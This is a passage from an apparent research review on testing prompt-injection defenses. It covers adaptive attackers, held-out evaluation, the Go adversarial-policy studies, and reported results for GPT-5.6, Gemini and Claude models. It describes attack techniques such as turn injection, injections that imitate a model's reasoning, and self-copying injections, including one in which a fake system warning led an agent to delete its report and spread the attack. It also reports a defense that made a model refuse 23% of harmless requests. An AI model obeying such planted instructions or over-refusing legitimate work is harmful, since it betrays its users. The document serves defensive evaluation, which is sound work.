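One way to get such an attacker is to train it from scratch. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes separate attackers trained against the undefended version of each model and against two defended versions. Each attacker then made eight attempts on each of 108 held-out examples. But all the attackers drew on the same 16 hand-written patterns, so they may have missed some of the same attacks.

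A fresh attacker can also fail because its training never gets started. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports such failures when attackers trained directly against frontier models, even though they used PISmith's algorithm, which had reached 95% against the smaller GPT-5-nano. The paper's remedy was to train attackers against increasingly robust models. A developer can do the same by starting the fresh attacker on the original defender and then moving it through the saved ones.

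Paulus and colleagues tested a defender they had co-trained with an attacker against three outside attack methods. Its breach rates were generally higher than on fixed prompts, but lower than the baseline defenders'. The training had therefore helped against attacks that the co-trained attacker didn't write.

The outside attacker's strength matters a great deal. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, describes an attacker made of 16 cooperating agents. The researchers ran it with four models on 100 scenarios, with up to 150 queries to the defender per scenario.

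| Model running the attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash scenarios broken | Gemini 4 Argon scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 13% |

With its full budget of 320 queries, the strongest attacker broke 34% of the Gemini 4 Argon scenarios. A developer with only the three Flash attackers would have measured a perfect defense. (The attacker's goals were harmless, unrelated actions, and the researchers had turned off the protections that Google runs outside the model.)

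### Designing the test

The developer should set aside goals, scenarios, techniques and attackers for testing before the first round. Splitting test cases at random may not keep the training and test sets separate enough. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines 17 user tasks with 30 attacker instructions to make 510 test cases, then randomly assigns 310 to training, 100 to validation and 100 to testing. Most tasks and instructions will appear in both training and testing. Splitting by attacker instruction would be stricter, because no instruction would appear in both.

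#### Budgets and seeds

Every attacker must be allowed the same number of attempts in every round. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on 100 harmful requests, with and without a defense that hardens the prompt and checks the answer.

| | One fixed prompt | Ten tries, without seeing the replies | Ten tries, seeing the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 33% | 70% | 72% |
| Layered defense | 11% | 41% | 48% |

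Most of the rise came from repeated attempts rather than from learning how the defender responded. If the held-out attacker got ten tries and the loop's attacker got one, a developer could mistake the effect of the extra tries for a gap in the defense.

An attacker's success also depends on its training budget. In *AutoDojo* (2026), RL-Hammer and PISmith both did better against nearly every defense when they trained on their own published schedules instead of a matched budget. Matched budgets make comparisons between attackers fairer, but full budgets come closer to the worst case, so it is clearest to report the breach rate at several budgets.

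Bayoumi and colleagues also repeated the test with a new random seed. The totals were identical, but about a quarter of individual requests had different outcomes, so a single run doesn't reliably show which scenarios are safe. For attackers that train, evaluators should run several seeds and report both the average and the best run, since a real adversary would use the best.

#### Harmless requests

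The over-refusal check from the first section matters here too. On a small Llama model, Bayoumi and colleagues compared a reminder of the model's safety obligations with spotlighting, which marks the user's message as data. On fixed prompts, the breach rates were similar, at 8% with the reminder and 7% with spotlighting. After ten tries, they were 16% and 31%, which made the reminder seem much better. But the reminder also made the model refuse 23% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 14% for spotlighting.

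#### The positive control

A positive control is a test that should succeed if the method works. Here, it means running the held-out attacker on the original defender, from before the first round of retraining, with the same budget. Suppose the loop's attacker falls from 50% to 5% over the rounds. The held-out attacker also breaks the original defender 50% of the time, and there are three possible results for the final one:

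| Held-out attacker's breach rate | Share of its success lost | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 45% | 10% | The defender fits the loop's attacks, or the loop's attacker has weakened |
| 50% to 20% | 60% | The defender has improved, but less than the loop's figures suggest |
| 50% to 5% | 90% | The improvement extends to this attacker |

If the held-out attacker still succeeds 45% of the time, running the loop's final attacker on the original defender, as in the previous section, helps show whether the defender overfit or the loop's attacker became weaker. A success rate near 50% points to overfitting, and a rate near 5% points to a weaker attacker.

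Without the control, the final 5% would be uninformative, because an attacker that had managed only 6% against the original defender could also produce it. Even an attacker that passes the control can miss weaknesses in a stronger defender. In the Google DeepMind study, all three Flash attackers easily broke Gemini 3.6 Flash but missed weaknesses in Gemini 4 Argon that a stronger attacker found.

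Small samples can make these results unreliable. With 200 independent attacks on each defender, a fall in attack success rate from 50% to 45% has a standard error of 5 points, so it could easily be chance. Detecting a fall of that size reliably would take about 1,600 attacks on each defender.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had breach rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used four kinds of adaptive attack: gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human attacks from a competition with more than 500 participants. For each defense, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

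| Type of defense | Defense | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Prompting | RPO | Gradient | 96% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
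| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | Search | 76% |

(The search results for filters and for the first two prompting defenses are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. Search reached 95% against MELON when the attacker knew how the defense worked.)

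The automated search succeeded by adapting known strategies to each defense, and did not seem to produce any new ones. A defense that resists the published examples of a technique may therefore still fail against a better-adapted version.

#### A fixed test that fails its control

Nasr and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's standard fixed injection. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so its 0% breach rate on the defended versions is not evidence that the defenses worked. Their search attack broke the undefended model in 75% of the 80 scenarios, which made it possible to compare defenses.

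| Defense on GPT-5 Mini | Fixed injection | Search | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |

In the adaptive tests, PromptGuard made no difference, while spotlighting cut the breach rate by more than a third without hurting performance on clean tasks. The benefit depended on the model, though. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the rate only from 100% to 99%.

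#### Human attackers

In the human competition's scenarios, the fixed attack never succeeded, but at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries each.

The 100% figure for humans combines many people's attempts, often from hundreds of people per scenario, while the search had one run. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is good evidence that the defenses could be broken, but weaker evidence that a typical expert beats an automated attacker.

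Automated attackers have since improved. According to the Google DeepMind report, attacks from a large public competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, while Google DeepMind's own automated attacker still breaks them. But the competition attacks were replayed, so the figure doesn't show how well people would do if they could adapt to the new models.

Most of the 12 defenses did not come from iterated red teaming. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, the training that produced meaningful robustness optimized attacks inside the loop, although it protected only against the kinds of attack used there. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against fixed tests than against iterated training.

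### Transfer across benchmarks

How well a defense works can also depend on the tasks it was built for. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran existing prompt-injection defenses on several benchmarks. The table shows their breach rates under fixed attacks.

| Defense | OPI | SEP | AgentDojo | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 42% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 7% | 38% |
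| PromptArmor | 31% | 69% | 6% | 37% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 29% | 32% | 25% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

OPI and SEP cover general tasks such as summarizing and answering questions, and WASP covers web pages. PISanitizer nearly eliminated breaches on three of the benchmarks but had no effect on WASP. PromptArmor helped a lot on AgentDojo but hardly at all on SEP. The underlying model also changed between some of the benchmarks, so the tasks may not explain all of the variation in results.

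Two fixed attacks broke PIGuard 72% and 80% of the time on a set of long government reports, even though it looks reliable in the table. Developers should therefore hold out types of tasks as well as attackers.

Geng and colleagues then built an adaptive attacker from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which rewrites an injection using ten strategies and feedback from the defense. PISanitizer's average breach rate across 13 datasets was 4% and 11% under two fixed attacks but 86% under the adaptive one. Attention Tracker was the only defense that kept the adaptive attacker's breach rate near zero, and it did so by blocking so much that the model's average score on clean tasks fell from 74% to 15%.

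The defenses also did poorly when the attacker planted false information instead of an instruction. Without a defense, this worked 81% of the time on one question-answering dataset. It worked just as often with PIGuard, probably because there was no instruction for it to detect. A held-out test that varies only the wording of instructions would miss this weakness.

### Nine rounds of training in Go

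Go programs offer a longer history of attack and defense, and the results are easy to judge because every game has a clear winner. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that plays badly by human standards but beats KataGo, one of the strongest programs. In its cyclic attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones and fails to detect that the ring is in danger of capture. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

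In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds of iterated training. In each round, the defender trained until its results against the latest attacker leveled off, then the attacker trained against the new defender. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained against but did much worse against new ones.

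Tseng and colleagues also tested versions of KataGo that its developer had trained on examples of the cyclic attack. The table gives the attackers' win rates. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and it plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 version, no defense | Original cyclic attacker | 97% | 4,096 |
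| December 2023 version | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 version | New "gift" attacker | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024 version | Another retrained cyclic attacker | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Loop's last attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 81% | 512 |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4% | 4,096 |

The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but the gift attacker beat it with a different trick, getting it to give up two stones for no benefit.

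The fresh attacker had never played against the defenders from earlier rounds, and its training used less than 5% as much computation as the final defender's. But it also learned a cyclic attack. The defender had learned to stop particular versions of the attack but not the attack in general, even though human players find the versions about equally easy to handle. Similarly, a language model could learn to resist one kind of role play and still fail against another.

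The loop also produced misleadingly good results. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attackers did relatively poorly against the defenders they were training to beat. But the last attacker beat the defenders from every round, even when those defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attackers in those three rounds had got stuck and that the defenders were no stronger than the final one. A developer who stopped at round 8 would have overestimated the defense because the attacker was weak.

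### How a held-out attacker gets used up

The two attackers that beat the December 2023 version of KataGo were held out only until February 2024, when the developer added positions from both to the training data. That was a sensible way to improve KataGo, but good results against those attackers no longer showed how it would do against unfamiliar ones. To find out, Tseng and colleagues had to train another attacker, which won 56% of its games.

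A held-out attacker can stop being a fair test even if the defender never trains on its attacks. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a defender, each with a true breach rate of 20%, and tests each one with 100 held-out attacks. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 13%, purely by luck. If the developer picks that version and reports the 13%, the result overstates its robustness. Repeatedly changing the training after reading the held-out attacker's successes causes a similar problem, and can also fit the defender to that attacker's techniques.

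One remedy is to keep several attackers in reserve, test each major version with a new one, and then move the used attacker into the training pool. However, it is hard to find enough good attackers. The Google DeepMind researchers could rerun almost none of the published adaptive attackers on new models, because most groups withhold their code or trained attackers to prevent misuse. The one open attacker they could use broke only 2 of 80 scenarios.

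Another remedy is a sealed test. A separate team holds the attacker, runs it at milestones fixed in advance, and tells the developers only whether the breach rate was below a threshold. The team hands over the successful attacks when it retires the attacker. Where possible, the sealed attacker should be able to adapt, not just replay stored attacks.

Even pass-or-fail answers reveal something, so the number of uses needs a limit. For a sealed set of *n* independent attacks that has already given *k* pass-or-fail answers, a standard worst-case bound puts the measured breach rate within this distance of the true one, with 95% confidence:

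margin = √[(ln 40 + k ln 2) / (2n)]

With 1,000 attacks, the margin is 4.3 points on first use, 7.3 points after ten pass-or-fail answers and 13.8 points after 50. Reporting the exact number of successes widens the margin much faster, because one count can reveal as much as ten pass-or-fail answers. The formula applies to a fixed set of attacks, so rotation is the safer rule for an attacker that adapts.

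### Measuring the cost of success

A defense that makes an attack take days instead of minutes is useful even if the attack eventually succeeds, and developers can measure that change. These tests can therefore be informative despite the objection that a strong enough attacker always wins, so a breach doesn't show whether the defender has improved. The record so far partly supports this objection for defenses that rely on the model itself.

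Suppose an attacker eventually breaks 90% of scenarios in both round 1 and round 8, but the median number of queries rises from 20 to 2,000. The final breach rate is the same, but a typical success takes about a hundred times as many queries. In the earlier example, if every try has the same chance of success, an attacker needs an average of 2 tries per success at a 50% breach rate, 2.2 at 45%, 5 at 20% and 20 at 5%.

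A measure of how many queries an attack needs has to account for the scenarios it fails to break. Nasr and colleagues report that the search needed a median of 58 queries to break undefended GPT-5 Mini and 73.5 to break it with spotlighting. These medians understate the increase because they leave out the scenarios that the search never broke. With spotlighting, it broke fewer than half, so the median over all scenarios is more than the 800 queries allowed, while the median without a defense is within that limit. Plotting the share of scenarios broken against the number of queries avoids this problem.

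In the Go experiments, the nine rounds made KataGo substantially harder to attack only when it searched deeply. When KataGo used 256 visits, the fresh attacker was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, the fresh attacker still won only 4% of games after about 1,400 GPU-days, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to win against deeper search.

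Attack effort can also be measured by how long experts need to succeed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The testers still got past every system's safeguards. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. He also reports that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock and other harmful content took 10 minutes, so comparisons between rounds should keep the topic fixed.

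The attacker should stay fixed too, because if the attacker and defender both improve, the effort needed for a successful attack may not change, as in the Red Queen problem. The effort the newest attacker needs to beat the current defender is a better guide to present risk.

Some defenses have also held against strong attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all of the secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked them all later. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan their actions before reading untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked in most of their scenarios. Such designs suit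 only some tasks, but they show that a held-out attacker can fail for reasons other than its own weakness.

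## Results reported for production models

When OpenAI, Google or Anthropic reports that a new model is harder to break, the evidence usually comes from an attacker the company built, and sometimes the model was trained on that attacker's output. Such results can still be informative, but a low breach rate is stronger evidence of a real defense gain if the attacker could adapt to the finished model and wasn't used to train it.

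### GPT-5.6

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6 and then tested the model on prompt injections in several ways. Wallace and colleagues report these results for injections hidden in tool outputs and files:

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | No | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
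| Live red-teaming exercise | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks from a 2025 public challenge | People | No | None succeeded |

OpenAI measured how often each attack worked over several trials against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and withheld the stronger half for testing. It also withheld all tasks in which an agent writes and runs code, and one dataset from each area of use, such as web search.

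At the lower end of the range, some groups of withheld attacks still succeeded up to half the time. Part of that may be due to grading noise or ambiguous test cases, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from reaching 100%. The coding tasks are the most demanding of the three because GPT-5.6's injection training had left out that kind of work. But all the attacks came from GPT-Red, so this test can't show how GPT-5.6 handles techniques that GPT-Red doesn't use.

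#### The live exercise

For the live exercise, OpenAI copied the scenarios of the 2025 challenge and let GPT-Red practice on each defender before submitting an attack. OpenAI ran the same attacker on every model from GPT-5.3 onward, and the success rate fell with each release. Because the attacker stayed the same, a weakening attacker can't explain the trend. GPT-Red had also passed a positive control by far outperforming human red-teamers in these scenarios against GPT-5.1.

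GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did not face GPT-Red on equal terms. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, so it may have already learned GPT-5.5's weak points, but it had to find GPT-5.6's during the exercise. Both differences would lower GPT-5.6's breach rate relative to GPT-5.5's.

GPT-Red's attacks can succeed against models it did not train against. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from its training run on such versions of GPT-5, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models, but those models were also easier to break. A fairer comparison would continue GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6 until its success rate levels off, then repeat the replay test.

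#### The human attacks

The human attacks don't have this problem, because GPT-Red didn't write them. But people wrote them in late 2025 to beat the models of that time, and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6. Recent Gemini models also resist nearly all replayed competition attacks, but Google DeepMind's adaptive attacker still breaks them (see the previous section).

GPT-5.6's two best results therefore have opposite weaknesses. GPT-Red could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had already been exposed to its style of attack. The human attacks were independent but couldn't adapt. GPT-5.6 could have produced both results by learning to resist little more than GPT-Red's repertoire and the best-known older attacks. A live attack by people, or by an automated attacker built elsewhere, would test that possibility better.

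#### How much came from red teaming

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because Wallace and colleagues report no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without its attacks. Each new model differs from the last in many other ways, and OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, so the earlier models in the series don't show how a model would perform without this kind of training.

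In smaller controlled runs, defenders that trained against a learning attacker became more robust to held-out attacks than defenders that faced a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could practice on the defender. So GPT-Red probably contributed to GPT-5.6's robustness, though this evidence is indirect and the size of the contribution is unknown.

The results also shouldn't be generalized beyond prompt injection in text, because GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks.

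### Google's search for new techniques

According to Damianakis and Psounis, who draw on Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google rewards Gemini 4's automated red team for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model rather than for rewording attacks it already has. Google aims to prevent the narrowing of attacks described in earlier sections this way.

A reward for new techniques should make repertoire exhaustion less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the red team's repertoire was broad. Google published neither its list of techniques nor any coverage figures, so outsiders can't check how many techniques the system found or compare it with AutoPI or GPT-Red.

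Damianakis and Psounis cite a result from the same report that shows how much an adaptive attacker can miss. With up to 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an attacker that could choose any technique in 60% of scenarios. It withstood the attacker in only 36% of scenarios when the attacker had to use turn injection, a form of structural spoofing that fakes a turn of the conversation.

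An attacker free to choose its attacks broke 40% of scenarios, while one restricted to turn injection broke 64%. The free attacker could have matched that rate by using turn injection throughout, so its 40% reflects a poor choice of attacks as well as the strength of the model.

One plausible explanation is that the free attacker spread its attempts too thinly. If every attempt with turn injection had the same chance of working, breaking 64% of scenarios with 150 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.7% per attempt. An attacker that used only a tenth of its attempts on the technique would then break about 10% of scenarios with it. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so the true drop would probably be smaller, but an attacker with a fixed number of attempts still has fewer for each technique when it tries more of them.

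A varied attacker may try every technique in a taxonomy but give up on some too soon, which limits what its results can establish. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that developers report results for each class of technique alongside the overall breach rate. Giving each class the full attempt budget would be even more informative, but it would require several times as many attempts.

### Anthropic's tests and an outside check

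Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security", because a model can do well against familiar patterns and still fail against new ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic's adaptive tests for coding and computer use deliberately favor the attacker, so their breach rates are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

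The same system card contains an example of uneven hardening. After Anthropic trained the model to recognize injections in tool results, early snapshots became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. Anthropic found the problem because it tested both routes. A red team that attacked only through tool results would have recorded steady progress and missed the regression.

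Damianakis and Psounis also ran attackers they chose themselves against Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model. This test is more independent than any a developer runs with its own attacker.

| Attack | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| AutoPI | 6 of 97 |
| Climbing the Hill | 5 of 97 |
| PIMiner | 5 of 97 |
| AutoDojo | 4 of 57 |

(AutoDojo does not support the hardest of the four task suites. All six of AutoPI's successes fell within the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo could run.)

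Damianakis and Psounis describe AutoPI's breach rate as 20 to 50% higher than its rivals', a difference of only one or two scenarios. AgentDojo's fixed injection alone broke four scenarios, so adaptation added almost nothing. But on the open model Qwen3.6-35B, the fixed injection broke 10.4% of scenarios, while the best adaptive attacker broke 84%.

Four attackers built by different methods all did poorly against Haiku 5.5, which is better evidence of a strong defense than a low score from any one of them. But they could still share a limitation, such as a weak model writing the attacks. An open model wrote AutoPI's, and a weak attack model can miss what a stronger one finds, as in the Google DeepMind study of agent swarms. Running the same four methods with a stronger attack model would show whether the low scores came from weak attacks or a strong defense.

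### The 2025 injection challenge

Public competitions are independent of the developer's red team, and participants can adapt their attacks to the model. The largest recent competition for hidden injections took place in late 2025. Gray Swan, the security company behind it, reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes.

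The organizers set up 41 scenarios with 13 leading models. Some models acted as email assistants, shopping bots or smart-home controllers, while others wrote code or operated a computer. Participants hid instructions in data the agent would read. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user, a stricter standard than most benchmarks use.

Some attacks succeeded against every model. Participants made 8,648 successful attacks, about 3% of their attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

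If participants divided their attempts evenly among the 13 models, the 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 amounts to about 100 successful attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, compared with about eight at a rate of 8.5%. The gap between the models is therefore a real difference in the effort an attacker needs, though neither model was safe from a persistent attacker.

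#### Gemini 2.5 before and after

Gemini 2.5 Pro's position is notable because Google had already hardened the Gemini 2.5 models through automated red teaming. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that continually probed Gemini's defenses and called such red teaming a core part of its security strategy. SecurityWeek reports that Google fine-tuned Gemini on injections the system generated. Adaptive attackers had earlier raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defenses in 16 of 24 cases.

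The later competition doesn't show that this training failed, because it included no untrained version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might have done even worse. But outsiders still found many attacks that the developer's own red team had missed. One possible reason is that the training attacks SecurityWeek describes were designed to obtain sensitive information, whereas the competition also covered shopping, home controls and coding.

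#### People compared with GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues also used the challenge's scenarios to compare people with automated attackers, replacing the human attacks with new ones and using GPT-5.1 as the defender. Without practice on the defender, GPT-5.5 did about as well on average as the human attackers. Practice made it considerably better, and GPT-Red did best.

This makes GPT-5.6's low breach rate against GPT-Red more impressive than its perfect score against the human attacks, at least in terms of attack strength. The same may not hold for attack variety. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red never tries, and a higher average success rate wouldn't reveal that gap.

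The attacks from the challenge all failed when OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.6, although people had written them for a range of models. Either they depended on weaknesses that newer models no longer have, or they needed small changes that a live attacker could have made. Letting some of the original participants revise their attacks for GPT-5.6 would show which explanation is right.

### Comparing models and releases

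Published breach rates for different models are not necessarily comparable. The table orders several of them roughly by how independent the attacker was from the developer.

| Model | Breach rate | Attacker | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Under 4% | GPT-Red, also used in training | Attempts |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | Adaptive attacker in Google's tests | Scenarios, within 150 attempts |
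| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | Google DeepMind's agent swarm | Scenarios, within 320 queries |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | AutoPI, from outside researchers | Scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | Human competitors | Attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | Human competitors | Attempts |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. The others differ in scenarios and goals as well as attackers, and some count successful attempts while some count scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

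That last difference alone can be large. Suppose 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeed. If every attempt in every scenario has a 4% chance of success, 150 attempts per scenario would break more than 99% of scenarios. If instead 4% of scenarios break every time and the rest never do, 150 attempts would break only 4%. The average over attempts is the same in both cases, so GPT-5.6's figure doesn't show whether that model is more or less robust than the Gemini models.

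Even when two releases share a benchmark, the attempt budget may differ, which can change the breach rate without any change in the model.

#### Safeguards around the model

The breach rate also depends on the safeguards around the model. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against the models without the additional protections in its products, and Wallace and colleagues note that this makes the breach rate higher than real attackers would achieve. If the next release were tested with those protections, the rate could fall even if the model itself were no better.

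Damianakis and Psounis give a sense of how large this effect could be. They replayed one successful injection in each of 351 scenarios where AutoPI had broken Qwen3.6-35B, this time with a protective system around the same model.

| Protective system | Injections that worked again |
|---|---|
| DRIFT | 2.6% |
| Progent | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 8.3% |

More than nine in ten attacks stopped working even though the model had learned nothing, so the fall in attack success would be misleading as a measurement of the model. The remaining success rates are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, because AutoPI had no chance to adapt to the new systems. The systems also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points, which may or may not be acceptable in a product.

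Products can also change without a new model name. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using a red team trained by reinforcement learning to find and patch weaknesses in the company's browser agent. Two tests of the same product a month apart may involve different defenses. The breach rate may also differ for users who choose a faster setting than the one OpenAI tested, which was roughly the models' high reasoning level.

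A useful comparison between releases would run the same attacker with the same budget on both models, first without outside safeguards and then with them. OpenAI's series of results from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 comes close to the comparison without safeguards.

### Weaknesses found after hardening

Readers can also judge a reported improvement by what people or automated attackers found afterward. A newly discovered attack can show what the earlier tests left out, but it doesn't mean the improvement was false.

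OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 substantial robustness training, including training to prioritize the developer's instructions over those in less trusted text. GPT-Red later learned to write injections that imitate the defender's reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's instructions as conclusions it has already reached. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks in a test where the attacker wrote directly into the conversation. These attacks are close to a real example of technique D from the first section, which the loop's attacker never used and the defender could not resist.

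GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks of the same kind. If OpenAI chose the test attacks partly because they had beaten earlier models, the comparison probably exaggerates how weak GPT-5.1 was. OpenAI also already knew about the technique when it trained GPT-5.6, so the result can't show how GPT-5.6 would do against an unfamiliar one.

Outside testers have reported breaking newer models. The security company PromptArmor builds attacks from real-world incidents and tests them on long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a benchmark designed to produce breaches is a poor guide to how common they are. Google also keeps looking for new injection attacks on Gemini in its Workspace products, through internal and external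 programs that include human red teams.

#### Injections that copy themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a type of prompt injection that spreads like a computer worm. An agent reads a message containing the injection and copies it into its own emails or files, where other agents may read it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. According to *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026), the company published the finding because the type of attack was new, not because of a real incident.

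OpenAI found these injections in June, while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The vulnerable models were GPT-5.5 and one based on GPT-5.4-mini. The disclosure is therefore evidence about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already hardened with attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, and not evidence of a vulnerability in the finished GPT-5.6.

The self-copying attacks were new mainly in their goal. OpenAI kept its usual red-teaming goals but also required the injection to make the defender repeat it somewhere others could see. In one case, the attack was disguised as a system warning in a dataset, and the agent deleted the report it was writing and copied the attack into a file. False warnings were already a familiar technique, so under a taxonomy of techniques such as PIAtlas, little or nothing about this discovery would count as new, even though a self-copying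 attack can do far more damage than one that stops at its first victim.

These attacks did not always require a specially trained attacker. CBINEWS reports that a GPT-Red-style model found the email and file attacks, while GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found a more elaborate one. That attack led another copy of GPT-5.5 through a series of Slack messages before getting it to pass the injection on. A red team with a capable attacker can therefore still miss a weakness because nobody has given the attacker the relevant goal.

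OpenAI has since added self-replication to the goals GPT-Red pursues in training and expects future models to resist such injections better. A low breach rate on that goal would then show that the training had worked on a known problem. To look for the next such gap, OpenAI would need goals that the training's designers had not thought of, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose some of them.
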